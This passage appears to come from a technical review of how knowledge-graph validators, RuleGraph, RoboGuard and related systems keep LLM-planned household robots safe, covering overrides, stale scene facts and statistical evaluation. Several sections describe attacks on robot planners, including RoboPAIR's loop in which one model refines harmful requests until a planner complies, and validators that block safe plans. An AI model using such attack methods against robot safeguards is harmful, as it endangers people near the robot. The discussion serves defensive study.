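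Repair should also change the plan, not the facts. *SCOPE* (2026) builds datasets for training planners, and when planning halts because a fact is missing from the scene graph, it finds the missing precondition and adds it. This is harmless in an invented scene, but on a real robot the same repair would record the microwave as open without opening it. The supervisor system can similarly respond to an unsolvable problem by adding a missing action, such as start-microwave, to its planning model. This could help a lot during development, but in a working robot a person should approve any change to what the validator checks.

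### Completing only the safe part of a request

Some requests can't pass as a whole but contain something worth doing. Taheri and colleagues built RuleGraph for these. It uses a language model at most stages and works like this:

1. It replaces vague references with objects in the scene, so that "the bladed object" becomes the knife.
2. It splits the request into parts, keeping their wording and order.
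3. It judges each part in the context of the whole request. It also looks for parts that are harmful only in combination, and removes the smallest set that breaks the combination.
4. It selects the relevant safety rules from those it wrote for the scene beforehand.
5. It derives a safe goal from the legitimate parts, then checks whether reaching that goal would bring back the harm. If no safe goal remains, it refuses.
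6. For each rule, it writes a separate plan that reaches the goal without breaking that rule.
7. It merges the plans in pairs until one plan satisfies every rule.

In one RuleGraph example, the robot has to put a remote control, two books and a cup on the couch, switch on the television and balance an open bottle on top of it. RuleGraph rejects the part about the bottle and keeps the rest. Three rules apply, so it starts with three plans, merges the first two, and then merges the result with the third.

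To merge two plans, the model receives the safe opening part of each and writes a new complete plan for the combined rules. It doesn't join the plans end to end, because the result could break a rule that each plan obeys alone. If the two plans are already identical, RuleGraph treats them as one and combines their rules.

Each plan, merged or not, goes through two checks. First, a program simulates the plan and tests the preconditions of its actions. It rejects a grab, for example, if the object is somewhere else or the robot's hands are full. These preconditions cover only physical feasibility. A language-model judge then compares the plan with the safety rules. The planner must explain how its plan avoids each harm, but the judge doesn't receive that explanation, so a persuasive argument can't make up for an unsafe step.

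If a plan still breaks a rule after seven attempts, RuleGraph revises the goal and starts planning again. It refuses if the new goal is unsafe, infeasible or the same as before.

### RuleGraph's results and cost

Taheri and colleagues tested RuleGraph on 70 attacks based on RoboGuard's benchmark and on 97 long requests that they built themselves. The correct response to all 70 attacks is to refuse. Most of the 97 requests combine harmless tasks with one attack, and the robot has to complete the harmless part exactly. Every system used GPT-4o:

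| System | Attack success (70 attacks) | Attack success (97 requests) | Task success (70 attacks) | Task success (97 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no defence | 98.57% | 100% | 1.43% | 0% |
| one plan, revised by a judge | 4.29% | 14.43% | 87.14% | 18.56% |
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 9.28% | 82.86% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 5.15% | 94.29% | 19.59% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 98.57% | 83.51% |

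Attack success is the share of requests whose harmful outcome appears in the final plan, and task success is the share that the system handled correctly. RuleGraph also completed all 40 purely safe requests, so its 0% attack success doesn't come from refusing everything. Its attack success stayed at 0% when the attacker could see its internal decisions, while RoboGuard's rose to 10% and SafePlan's to 8.57%. RuleGraph again blocked all 70 attacks when Gemini-3.1-flash-lite replaced GPT-4o.

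The task success figures on the 97 requests are weaker evidence against RoboGuard and SafePlan than they appear. The team wrote this set to expose systems that judge a request as a whole, as both of these do, so they had little chance of completing just the harmless part. The attack success figures are a fairer comparison, but the counts are small. On the 70 attacks, 5.71% is four attacks and 2.86% is two. Even zero successes in 97 requests is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of about 3%.

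Much of RuleGraph's advantage may come from the splitting and the safe goal. When the team replaced the graph of separate plans with a single plan checked against all the rules, attack success rose only to 2.06%, or two requests. Task success fell to 67.01%, still more than three times that of any other system. The simpler version might be good enough for a household robot.

It would certainly take less computation. Taheri and colleagues give no running times, token counts or numbers of model calls, but the design puts rough bounds on the number of calls. With eight relevant rules and no identical plans, RuleGraph needs 15 planning loops, eight for the separate rules and seven for the merges. If each attempt takes one call to write the plan and one to judge it, the loops take between 30 and 210 calls, plus those for the earlier stages and any restart. Identical plans reduce the number. RoboGuard,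 by comparison, writes all its constraints in one call.

Partial completion also needs care with ordinary users. RuleGraph's prompt tells the model to reject a part only on "positive evidence of harm", never because a detail is missing. This avoids needless refusals, but it means RuleGraph will not ask who the hot drink is for. A robot that leaves something out should tell the user, who may otherwise assume it did everything.

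### Asking a person

The system should ask the person when neither the graph nor the robot's cameras can supply a missing fact. Qi and colleagues have their language model ask questions before it plans, so when someone says "I am thirsty", it asks which drink they want and whether it should be warm. Asking also works after a failed check if the question is about the missing fact, such as "Is the blue cup microwave-safe?" The system can store the answer with its source and time, and use it again. If the system only asks "The plan failed a safety check. Continue anyway?", the person may say yes without knowing what went wrong.

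Each question takes some of the person's attention, and a robot that asks too often has much the same problem as one that blocks safe plans.

### When a person overrides the validator

Sometimes the person knows that the check has failed and wants the robot to go ahead. Qi and colleagues provide for this with a function *H*, which changes the knowledge graph *KG* into a new graph *KG′*:

*KG′* = *H*(*KG*, {*a* : *V*(*a*, *KG*) = False and a person has overridden the rejection}).

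Here *V*(*a*, *KG*) is the validator's verdict on action *a*. The system gets the action approved by editing the facts that blocked it, and the robot can then follow a path around what the paper calls "now-invalidated obstacles".

Suppose someone in a hurry tells the robot to use the wet corridor just this once. If the system records this by changing the corridor's floor from "wet" to "dry", the validator will accept this trip but also the next one, perhaps for a different person who never agreed to the risk. Any other rule that depends on the floor, such as one against carrying hot drinks over wet surfaces, will also stop working. If the robot slips, an auditor will find a log that shows a dry corridor and a plan that passed every check. Qi and colleagues keep task logs, but they don't describe an expiry for overrides or a separate record of them.

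The mistake is to record a permission as a fact. The person has accepted a risk, and the floor is still wet. A safer design leaves the graph alone and stores the exception separately:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | never enter a place with a wet floor |
| Action | goto(living_room) from the kitchen, through the corridor |
| Facts at the time | corridor floor is wet |
| Approved by | the person's name, with the reason they gave |
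| Valid | from 10:42 to 10:52, for one trip |

The validator still runs the check and still finds the violation. It then looks for an exception that matches the rule, the action and the time. If *E*(*t*) is the set of actions with a valid exception at time *t*, the robot may carry out *a* only if

*V*(*a*, *KG*) = True, or *a* ∈ *E*(*t*).

The log then records the check as "failed, allowed by exception" instead of "passed". The rule applies again automatically after one trip or ten minutes, so nobody has to remember to restore it.

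Exceptions should apply only to safety rules, because a robot can't put a cup through a closed door even with permission. For some safety rules, the person giving the order probably shouldn't be able to make an exception, especially where someone else would bear the harm. For example, an adult can accept the risk of a spill in the corridor, but not on behalf of a child playing there.

A person may also override a check because the graph is wrong. If they say the floor has dried, the system should add this to the graph as a new claim about the corridor, labelled with its source and time, rather than treat it as a request for an exception. The robot should also look at the floor again if it can.

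## When the graph is wrong or out of date

The 14-action plan takes the spoon out of the cup because the graph lists a spoon there. If the camera had missed the spoon, a plan without the third and fourth actions would pass every check, and the robot would heat the metal spoon.

A validator checks a plan against the graph's description of the room. If the facts in the graph are true and the action definitions are right, an accepted plan can run without breaking a rule. GARV's certificates depend on their graph in the same way. When a fact is false, the reasoning is still correct, but its conclusion may not hold in the robot's actual kitchen.

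### Four faults

| Fault | Kitchen example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Object missed | the camera doesn't detect spoon_1 in the cup | the validator lets the robot heat metal |
| Object or relation misidentified | the software labels a steel spoon as wooden, or puts cup_1 on the countertop | it lets the robot heat metal, or rejects a correct pick_up |
| Expired fact | someone mops the corridor after the camera last saw it dry | it accepts the route through the wet corridor |
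| Property never recorded | nobody has entered whether cup_1 is microwave-safe | it rejects the plan if the rule needs confirmation, and accepts it otherwise |

A robot that looks again can notice a spoon it missed or a wet floor, but it has to learn from a person or a manual whether a cup is microwave-safe.

*SCOPE* reports that graphs written by language models often lack properties such as "openable", which leaves the planning software unable to find any plan. That failure reveals the missing property, but a missing safety property may produce no error, because the robot can put a cup in the microwave whether or not the graph records the cup's material.

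### How small error rates add up

Suppose the original seven-action plan relies on 21 facts, three for each action. If each fact is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.98²¹ ≈ 0.65.

About one plan in three would therefore rely on at least one false fact. The 14-action plan relies on 42 facts, so the chance that all are right falls to 43%. For all 21 facts to be right in 90% of plans, each fact would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

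Real errors are correlated. One blurred image can put the cup, the spoon and a plate on the wrong surface, and an error in the robot's estimate of its own position can shift everything it records. As a result, more plans rely only on true facts, but the others rely on several false ones at once. In the extreme case, where all 21 facts are right or wrong together, 98% of plans would rely only on true facts. The error rate also varies between facts. The graph is rarely wrong about whether the kitchen exists but may often be wrong about where a spoon is.

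Most of these errors waste time without hurting anyone. If the cup's location is wrong, the validator rejects a good plan or the robot reaches for a cup that isn't there. Only a few facts, such as what is in the cup and whether the floor is dry, determine whether the robot does harm. If each plan depends on three such facts, at least one is wrong in about 6% of plans under the same assumptions. If the graph lists a dry corridor as wet, the robot takes a 4 m detour, but if it lists a wet corridor as dry, the robot could slip. How often the graph lacks a hazard that is present in the room is therefore a much better guide to safety than the graph's overall accuracy.

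### How accurate are graphs made from photographs?

Ekpo and colleagues tested how well vision-language models build the scene graphs that VeriGraph uses. The scores for links are F1 scores, which combine the share of true links that the model found with the share of its reported links that were true:

| Scene | Links, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whole graph right, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Links, GPT-4V | Whole graph right, GPT-4V |
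|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.93 | 73% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Tableware | 0.90 | 39% | 0.95 | 89% |
| Kitchen | 0.59 | 4% | 0.87 | 65% |

The kitchen results also suggest that errors cluster in some graphs. With five links per scene, about half the graphs would be entirely right if each link independently had an 87% chance of being right. GPT-4V got 65% entirely right. The comparison is rough because an F1 score isn't exactly the chance that a link is right.

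A real kitchen would be harder, because these scenes had only three to seven objects and the prompt listed every object name that could occur. People made the reference graphs by correcting GPT-4V's own output, so any error they missed would count in GPT-4V's favour. These models are old, though, and current ones probably do better.

Ekpo and colleagues attribute most of VeriGraph's failures to errors in its generated graphs, since nearly all plans succeeded when the graphs were correct. They also note that constraint checking can't correct a graph's structure. Their experiments suggest that smaller models running locally can plan well from a correct graph but struggle to produce one. If the budget allows only one strong model, it is probably better to use it to generate the graph than to write the plan.

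### Small objects and moved objects

An object can disappear from the graph even after the camera has detected it. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *HSGNav* by giving two kinds of memory the same images and detections from simulated homes. The first built a separate three-dimensional object from each detection and kept usable evidence for only 33% of the target placements that the detector had found. It could merge a mug with the furniture under it, for example. The second, HSGNav's own, attached small items to a piece of furniture as "hypotheses" that it could revise, and it kept usable evidence for 71%.

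A robot can notice changes more easily when it knows what to look for. In *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), Maggio, Shaikewitz and colleagues tested a robot in five rooms with four known objects each. Over ten missions, an experimenter swapped the positions of two objects at a time. The robot noticed all 20 absences and found 18 of the 20 objects in their new places.

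The same system did much worse on 110 pairs of indoor scenes from a public dataset, where it had to find every labelled object that had appeared. It found 41% of them, and only 6% of its reports were correct, even though it received exact camera positions and depth. One reason is that it often split large furniture into several objects and reported the pieces as new. A validator that used these reports would receive about 15 false objects for every real one and might reject many safe plans because of obstacles that don't exist.

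The system also looks for changes only in objects that someone has already asked about. This saves effort, but a robot that had only been asked about cups would not notice a new spoon. The list of objects to look for should therefore come from the safety rules as well as the robot's tasks.

Outdated records cause problems even when the robot can see well. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes DynaMem, a memory system that updates its map as the robot sees new things. In rooms that changed, DynaMem succeeded at picking up and dropping off objects 70% of the time, compared with 30% for a system with a fixed map. However, a moved object stays at its old location on DynaMem's map until a new observation gives a reason to remove it.

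Liao and colleagues tested whether it matters if the robot deletes such records. In 51 simulated sequences, they moved the target three times, then asked for it once more without moving it. One version of HSGNav withdrew a record when a fresh look contradicted it, and the other kept the record but could still add new ones:

| Measure | Records withdrawn | Records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Target found after the first move | 82.4% | 82.4% |
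| Target found after the third move | 78.4% | 60.8% |
| Target found again, without another move | 76.5% | 52.9% |
| Final search returned to a place already found empty | 3.9% | 27.5% |

If the robot finds that the cup has moved from kitchen_table to countertop, the system must remove the old link and add the new one. Otherwise, the validator could accept a pickup from either place.

### An age limit for each kind of fact

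*A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) divides changes into three time scales: continuous motion, such as people walking; changes to things like doors and furniture over minutes to days; and changes to the building over days to years. A single age limit for facts in the graph can't suit all three.

One way to set the limits is to estimate how often each fact changes. If a fact changes on average once every *T* hours, at random times, the chance that it has changed within *t* hours of the last observation is

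1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

For small risks this is roughly *t*/*T*, so a 2% risk allows an age of about 2% of *T*. With some guesses for the kitchen, the limits come out like this:

| Fact | Average time between changes | Age limit at 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| whether someone is in the corridor | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| location of cup_1 | 5 hours | 6 minutes |
| whether the corridor floor is wet | 3 days | about 1.5 hours |
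| layout of the rooms | 10 years | 10 weeks |

The validator treats a fact as "unknown" once it passes its time limit. For a hazard, a 2% risk may be too high. Reducing the risk to 0.1% would cut the limit for the corridor floor to about four minutes.

Changes tend to coincide with human activity. Cups move most at breakfast, and floors get wet when somebody cleans. A fact should therefore expire early when a known event could have changed it. If someone has been in the kitchen since the last observation, the system should check the contents of the cup again, however recent the entry is.

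For now, storing a time and a fixed limit for each fact is probably the practical choice. Storing a probability for each fact would be more precise, but *3D Scene Graphs* (2026), another survey, finds that researchers have paid little attention to how a graph should represent and update beliefs about past, present and future states.

### Confidence thresholds

Detection software usually gives each object a confidence score, and the system adds an object to the graph only if its score is above a chosen threshold. A high threshold keeps out false detections but also real objects that are small or partly hidden.

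The confidence threshold should depend on how the validator will use the fact. If the software reports a cup on the table with a confidence of 0.2, that is too low to support pick_up(cup_1, kitchen_table), but the same score for a spoon in the cup is enough to stop toggle_on(microwave_1) until the robot has looked again. HSGNav similarly varies its threshold during search, accepting detections on furniture surfaces at a confidence of 0.1 but requiring 0.4 for objects in the full image.

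The scores may not match the true chance of being right, so the system's designer should test the thresholds on images from the robot's own kitchen.

### Looking again before a hazardous step

Before the robot switches on the microwave, it should look into the cup. It has to look before put_in, because the spoon may be out of sight once the cup is inside.

Whether a robot detects an object depends heavily on its viewpoint. *Memory for Attention* (2026) measured how often software could detect 138 objects in simulated rooms. From random viewpoints, the average object was detectable only 15% of the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cup contains a spoon, and the software never reports a spoon that isn't there. If the robot finds nothing from a viewpoint that would reveal a spoon 15% of the time, the chance that the cup contains one falls only to 8.6%. If it finds nothing from above,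 where it would detect a spoon 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.1%. The graph should therefore record the cup's contents as inspected only after the robot has had a clear view inside.

Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, built a system called VAP-TAMP that chooses its viewpoints. To check a fact, it works like this:

1. It turns the fact into five differently worded questions, such as "Is the cup on the table?"
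2. A vision-language model answers each question from the same image, and the majority decides.
3. If the answers agree, the model also judges whether the view is clear enough.
4. If the answers conflict or the view is poor, the model suggests a direction, the robot moves and the process starts again, up to a fixed number of views.

Conflicting answers are a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all five answers come from one model and one image. A spoon hidden by the rim of the cup could produce the same wrong answer five times. The printed algorithm also returns its latest majority vote when it runs out of views, but for a safety condition it should return "unknown".

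A second look can also give the wrong answer. HSGNav compares new views with the stored record and decides whether the target is present, absent or misidentified. In 212 checks of small objects, 86.8% of its decisions were right. When it wrongly withdrew a record and later saw the object again, it recovered usable evidence in 93.3% of cases. An error rate of about one in eight is acceptable for finding a mug, but too high for the only check on a hazard.

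### Checking while the robot works

A plan that was correct at the start can fail because an action doesn't have its expected effect. VAP-TAMP therefore checks each action's preconditions just before the action and its effects just afterwards. If either check fails, it corrects the graph and makes a new plan.

Oloo and colleagues tested it on 100 household trials with a real robot, and 72 of them included at least one unexpected situation, such as a failed grasp or an object that someone had moved. VAP-TAMP completed 88% of the trials, while the two stronger comparison systems completed 76% and 69%. In simulation, they also removed one set of checks at a time:

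| Checks | Average of five tasks | Boiling water in a microwave |
|---|---|---|
| before and after each action | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| after only | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| before only | 41.5% | 17.6% |

The checks after each action mattered more here partly because the simulation made half of all grasps fail, and only a check afterwards can detect a failed grasp. In a home where people often move things, the checks beforehand might matter more.

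Petruzzellis and colleagues use HVR's validator for the same purpose. While the robot works, the validator compares the expected state with the state the robot observes, using the same action definitions as before execution. Any difference between the expected triples and those from the camera counts as a failure. For instance, an open action has failed if the expected triple is (microwave_1, state, open) but the camera shows a closed door. None of the six measures in their evaluation counts the failures this comparison catches, so its reliability is unknown.

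Comparing whole sets of triples can reveal facts that checking an action's conditions one at a time would miss. The preconditions and effects of put_in(cup_1, microwave_1) don't mention a spoon, so VAP-TAMP wouldn't ask about one. A comparison of triples could reveal the spoon, as long as the software also looks for observed triples that aren't in the expected set.

After a mismatch, the robot should stop and find the cause. The camera may be wrong, the action may have failed, or someone may have changed the room. Another view may resolve a camera error, while a failed action may only need another attempt. The robot also has to leave things safe when it stops. If the microwave is running, the robot should switch it off before waiting for a new plan.

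Every correction to the graph should also trigger a new check of the remaining actions. Suppose someone mops the hall while the water is heating. The planned route was safe when the robot started, but now both ways to the living room are wet. A new check finds this while the robot is still in the kitchen, where it can wait without blocking anyone.

### The cost of rechecking

Checking the remaining actions against the graph takes almost no time. Ekpo and colleagues say that VeriGraph's graph checks take negligible time compared with its model calls.

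Looking at the room takes longer than looking up a fact in the graph. Maggio and colleagues' system needs about 100 milliseconds to find an object in its stored images. VAP-TAMP needs at least six model queries per fact, five to answer the question and one to judge the quality of the view. If each of the 14 actions in the kitchen plan has three preconditions and one effect, checking them all would take at least 336 queries. At one second each, run one after another, they would take more than five minutes.

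Those checks can still save time overall. VAP-TAMP had the highest success rate in the real-robot trials and also the shortest execution time, perhaps because recovering from failures is slow.

A household robot could avoid most queries by rechecking only facts that affect safety or have passed their age limit. When it can't check everything, it may be enough to start with the objects whose records are oldest. In the fetching tests in *Memory for Attention*, this worked as well as, or better than, a schedule based on estimates of how often each object moves.

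### Who may write to the graph

A false entry affects every later plan that relies on it and can lead the software to infer other false facts. For example, if the graph wrongly lists cup_1 as empty, the software will conclude that the microwave contains no metal. If several robots share the graph, the error affects all of them. It may also go uncorrected, because a robot that relies on the entry has no reason to look again.

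For this reason, each source should be able to change only the facts it can know about:

- camera software can write locations and visible states, with a time and a confidence score
- the robot's control software can write the expected effects of an action, marked as predictions until a sensor confirms them
- named people can write properties such as materials, which cameras can't reliably determine
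- the planner can write nothing

Qi and colleagues update their graph from the logs of task sequences, whether or not the validator accepts the plan. Logs of rejected plans help find mistakes, but they include planned actions as well as ones that happened. If the software treated a logged put_in as proof that the cup was in the microwave, the graph would record something that never happened.

The robot still needs predictions, because its own actions make its map out of date. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that searches under a table for an object it has already moved. Its system, REALM, first predicts the result of an action, then updates its three-dimensional model from camera evidence and validates the update before accepting it. REALM can also restore any earlier version of the model exactly. The same feature would be useful in a knowledge graph. Someone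 who found a faulty camera could return to the last good version and remove everything that depended on the camera's entries.

Removing a hazard from the graph should also require stronger evidence than adding one. A single uncertain image can be enough to change the corridor floor from "dry" to "wet", but changing it back should require a clear view or confirmation from a named person.

### Safeguards that work without the graph

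In the trials by Maggio and colleagues, the robot found and followed a safe path to its target area on all 76 drives, but it completed the final approach to the object on only 64 because it sometimes came too close to a table. Errors had built up in its map, and it had no frequent depth measurements to detect nearby obstacles. The researchers call this the main drawback of their type of map and say that a depth sensor would fix it immediately.

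Collision avoidance should use live distance measurements rather than the graph. If a child runs into the corridor, the robot has to brake before any software has added the child to the graph. A force limit in the arm's controller protects someone whose hand is in the way, whatever the graph lists at that spot. An emergency stop should have its own circuit so that it still works if the computer that stores the graph crashes.

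Qi and colleagues put some of these functions in the graph, which stores gripping forces and helps assess collision threats. This is convenient for control, but a single wrong entry could then make both the validator and the protection meant to catch its mistakes fail. The graph can safely reduce speed or force below the fixed limits, as long as it can never raise those limits.

These safeguards cover only physical contact and movement. They would not stop a robot from putting a cup containing a spoon in the microwave, because it can do so slowly, gently and without touching anyone.

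## Measuring how far the check reduces unsafe actions

A validator can prevent accidents, such as a robot heating a spoon, but it can also block harmless errands. Measuring how often it does each over a year of errands requires running the same robot with and without the check. Most published tests do only part of this.

### What a sound test needs

The runs with and without the check must use the same planner, requests and scenes. If the robot with the check also has a newer language model or a better prompt, nobody can tell which change made it safer.

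Even then, a simple comparison can credit the check with effects that come from elsewhere. Facts from the graph improve a plan before anything checks it, and a rejected plan gets a second attempt, which often helps whatever the error message contains. Adding the parts one at a time separates these effects:

| Condition | What it shows, compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| planner alone | the starting point |
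| facts from the graph in the prompt | the value of the information |
| a check that rejects plans, with no second attempt | the value of the check |
| repair after a rejection | the value of repair |

Another useful test is to run the check with the graph of a different kitchen. The validator would still reject plans, but for reasons unrelated to the robot's actual kitchen. If accidents fell as much as with the right graph, the benefit would come only from the robot doing less.

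The test should include requests that are safe, requests that are harmful in any room, and requests that are harmless in one room and dangerous in another, all labeled before it starts. A graph matters most for the last group, and pairs of scenes that differ in a single fact are a good way to test it. For example, the robot might have to warm a cup with a spoon in it and then the same cup without the spoon. If the validator gives the same plan the same verdict both times, it did not use the fact about the spoon.

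Researchers need to label both rejected and executed plans as safe or unsafe so that they can count false rejections. In a simulator, they can run a rejected plan and see whether it does any harm. With a real robot, people who don't know the check's verdict can judge the plan from a recording of the scene.

Evaluators also need to measure outcomes using a source other than the validator's own graph. If the camera misses the spoon in the microwave, software that counts violations from the same graph finds none, and the test records a success even though the microwave sparks. The simulator's true state or a human observer would reveal the accident.

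A shared list of hazards can hide failures in the same way. Obi and colleagues define a command as operationally safe if no state the robot passes through contains a hazardous situation from HS, the set of foreseeable hazardous situations for that command, scene and user. This is a sensible target for a validator, but an incomplete way to score one, because a hazard that nobody foresaw is missing from HS and can't count against the system. Observers should therefore be free to report harm that isn't on the list.

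Ravichandran and colleagues propose that a robot safeguard should reduce unsafe behaviour in different settings, work with different planners, leave the robot as useful as before, and add little overhead or delay. A robot that never moves could get a perfect score on a test that measures only unsafe behaviour.

### A thousand plans

Suppose a planner writes 1,000 plans and 100 of them are unsafe. The check catches 90% of the unsafe plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones:

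| | Rejected | Executed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe plans | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Before the check, 10% of executed plans were unsafe. With the check, this fell to 10 out of 865, or about 1.2%. But 45 of the 135 rejections, or a third, were mistaken.

Both the number of unsafe plans executed and their share of all executed plans matter. If 100 of 1,000 plans are unsafe, a broken validator that rejects nine plans in ten at random would cut the number of unsafe plans executed to about 10. But the robot would execute only about 100 plans in total, so the unsafe share would still be about 10%.

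Let *p* be the share of plans that are unsafe before the check, *c* the share of those that it catches, and *f* the share of safe plans that it rejects. Then

unsafe share of executed plans = *p*(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)),

mistaken share of rejections = (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pc*).

With the same validator, the results depend heavily on *p*:

| Unsafe plans before the check | Unsafe share of executed plans | Mistaken share of rejections |
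|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 85% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 33% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

As planners write fewer unsafe plans, most rejections become mistakes, even if the validator works as well as before. People who see five wrong rejections for every correct one may start to override them all.

The test in the last row consisted entirely of attacks, so it can't measure false rejections. Ravichandran and colleagues generated the harmful requests with RoboPAIR, in which one language model writes a request and the robot's planner responds. A second model scores how harmful the response is, and a third scores whether it fits the robot's commands. The first model uses these scores to improve its request until one works or the attempts run out. This is a fair way to test a defence against a determined attacker. But because the search continues after failed requests, the 92% rate of unsafe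 plans without RoboGuard doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary users.

A single accuracy score is even less informative. Althobaiti and colleagues tested two classifiers of drone code on a set that was half unsafe. With flight rules in the prompt, both were right 70% of the time, but only the fine-tuned one blocked any safe code. If only 10% of the code were unsafe, 4.5% of the code approved by the fine-tuned classifier would be unsafe, compared with 6.3% for the other, but about four in five of the fine-tuned classifier's rejections would be of safe code.

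### What zero failures can show

Taheri and colleagues found no successful attack in 97 requests, which sounds like proof that RuleGraph never fails. If its true failure rate were *r*, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials would be

(1 − *r*)ⁿ.

A system that fails on 3% of requests (*r* = 3%) would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score on this test's 97 requests (*n* = 97). By the usual 95% standard, the result therefore rules out only failure rates above about 3%.

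A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 70 | 4% |
| 97 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same limit applies to results on false rejections. RuleGraph completed all 40 of its safe requests, but a system that refuses or mishandles 7% of safe requests could also complete all 40.

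Two systems that receive the same requests can be compared by counting the requests that only one of them got wrong. On the 70 attacks, RoboGuard failed four times and RuleGraph never did. If the two were equally good, all four failures would belong to the same system one time in eight by chance, so this is weak evidence. On the 97 longer requests, there were nine where only RoboGuard failed and none where only RuleGraph did. A split that uneven would happen by chance about once in 256 tests, which is strong evidence of a real difference, at least for requests like these.

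The same method gives weaker evidence that RuleGraph's main design choice helps block attacks. The simpler version, which checks one plan against all the rules, let two attacks through, compared with none for the full version. Chance would produce a split like that half the time. The drop in correctly handled requests, from 81 to 65, is much harder to explain by chance.

These calculations assume independent trials, but trials in robot tests often aren't independent. RoboGuard's 210 trials cover only seven harmful behaviours, with 30 trials for each. If the system had no good rule for one behaviour, it could fail many of that behaviour's 30 trials. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how RoboGuard would handle a new harmful behaviour than results from 210 unrelated requests would be.

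The labels can be wrong too. In RuleGraph's tests, a language model labelled each plan and people then verified every label. This is much better than relying on the model's labels alone, but people who see the model's answer first may tend to agree with it. Having people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers would show how often that happens.

### Two robots and four violations

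Qi and colleagues tested their graph-based check on two physical robots, a Yahboom mobile robot and a Realman robot with an arm. The Yahboom robot's commands included "Pick up the bread" and an instruction to find trash on the floor and put it in the bin. They ran each set of experiments at least 20 times and added random distractors.

These are the results by task, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Robot | Task | Success | Executability | Safety violations |
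|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahboom | locating items | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Yahboom | fetching and delivering | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Yahboom | cleaning | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Realman | sorting | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Realman | pouring water | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Realman | pick-and-place | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The paper's heading for the last three rows names the Yahboom robot, but the text assigns these tasks to the Realman.

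The team also compared the full system with seven others, on fetching, navigation and object handling:

| System | Type | Success | Time | Error rate | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | language model | 71% | 25 s | 15% | 12 |
| BERT | language model | 62% | 35 s | 18% | 13 |
| ProgPrompt | language model | 71% | 32 s | 12% | 11 |
| RoboBrain | graph | 75% | 25 s | 15% | 8 |
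| Robot Operating System with ontologies | graph | 76% | 25 s | 13% | 9 |
| Code as Policies | both | 80% | 25 s | 8% | 10 |
| Dynamic Knowledge Fusion | both | 78% | 23 s | 7% | 14 |
| Qi and colleagues' system | both | 90% | 35 s | 3% | 4 |

The graph-based check appears to have cut violations by about two thirds compared with the language models. But the other two systems that combined a language model with a graph had 10 and 14 violations, more than either system that used a graph alone. This suggests that adding a graph is not enough to make a language model safer.

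### Why the graph can't take the credit

Qi and colleagues' planner was ChatGPT-4. GPT-3 is an earlier generation, and BERT, from 2018, was designed to interpret text and fill in missing words, so it is an odd choice for writing plans. ProgPrompt is a method for prompting a language model to write a robot plan as a program, and the paper doesn't state which model it used in this test. Some of the gap between 4 violations and 12 may therefore be due to the difference in model generation.

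The paper does not test ChatGPT-4 with the same prompts and no graph. Those prompts could matter a good deal because they require clarifying questions about what the person wants before planning. Any combination of the newer model, the clarifying questions and the graph could therefore explain the result. The graph might even have contributed very little. If the robots ran the route query as printed in the paper, it could not have excluded any blocked paths.

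The violation counts are also reported without the number of runs. Four violations would be a poor record for a household robot in 20 runs but a fairly good one in 200. A rough test is still possible if every system had the same number of runs and the violations were independent. Under those assumptions, a split as uneven as 4 to 12 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. A split as uneven as 4 to 8 would occur about 39% of the time, so the advantage over RoboBrain, the best graph-only system with 8 violations, could easily be luck.

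The other scores don't settle the matter. The scores of 0.12 to 0.20 in the results by task may be shares of runs or something else, such as violations per action. If they are shares of runs, about one run in six still involved a violation, even with the check in place and ordinary requests. Pick-and-place runs would then have a 20% violation rate and a 96% success rate, so at least 16% of them would have broken a safety protocol and still counted as successes.

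The paper also doesn't list the "predefined safety protocols" that the robots could violate, or identify who or what counted the violations. Bumping a chair might count the same as pouring hot water on someone. If the system's own graph was used to count violations, the test would miss any that the graph can't detect, as happened with the spoon.

Some of the numbers are hard to reconcile. The paper defines executability as whether all the planned actions can run in the environment, and success as reaching all the goal conditions. Success should therefore rarely exceed executability, yet it does in five of the six tasks and equals it in the sixth. For sorting, success is 0.98 and executability is 0.80. The robot may have recovered from failed actions, or executability may be a share of actions instead of runs. The object-handling score for pouring water is 0.10 while its success rate is 0.94,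 which looks like a misprint, since a robot that couldn't handle the cups could hardly have poured the water. The overall success rate is 90% in the comparison and 95% in the conclusion, and the second figure matches the average of the six tasks.

The abstract of a later version of the paper adds graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour of a node, and Hamiltonian paths, which visit every node exactly once. The system that produced the figures above used neither, so its results aren't evidence for either.

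The experiments show that a robot with a strong planner, careful prompts and a graph did better than several alternatives. The graph may have contributed to that result, but the experiments don't show how much. The validator's two error rates are also unknown, because the paper doesn't report how many plans the graph rejected or whether those rejections were correct.

### The main studies side by side

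The other studies measure such different things that the third column matters as much as the result:

| Study | What the graph did | Type of measure | Result | Setting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
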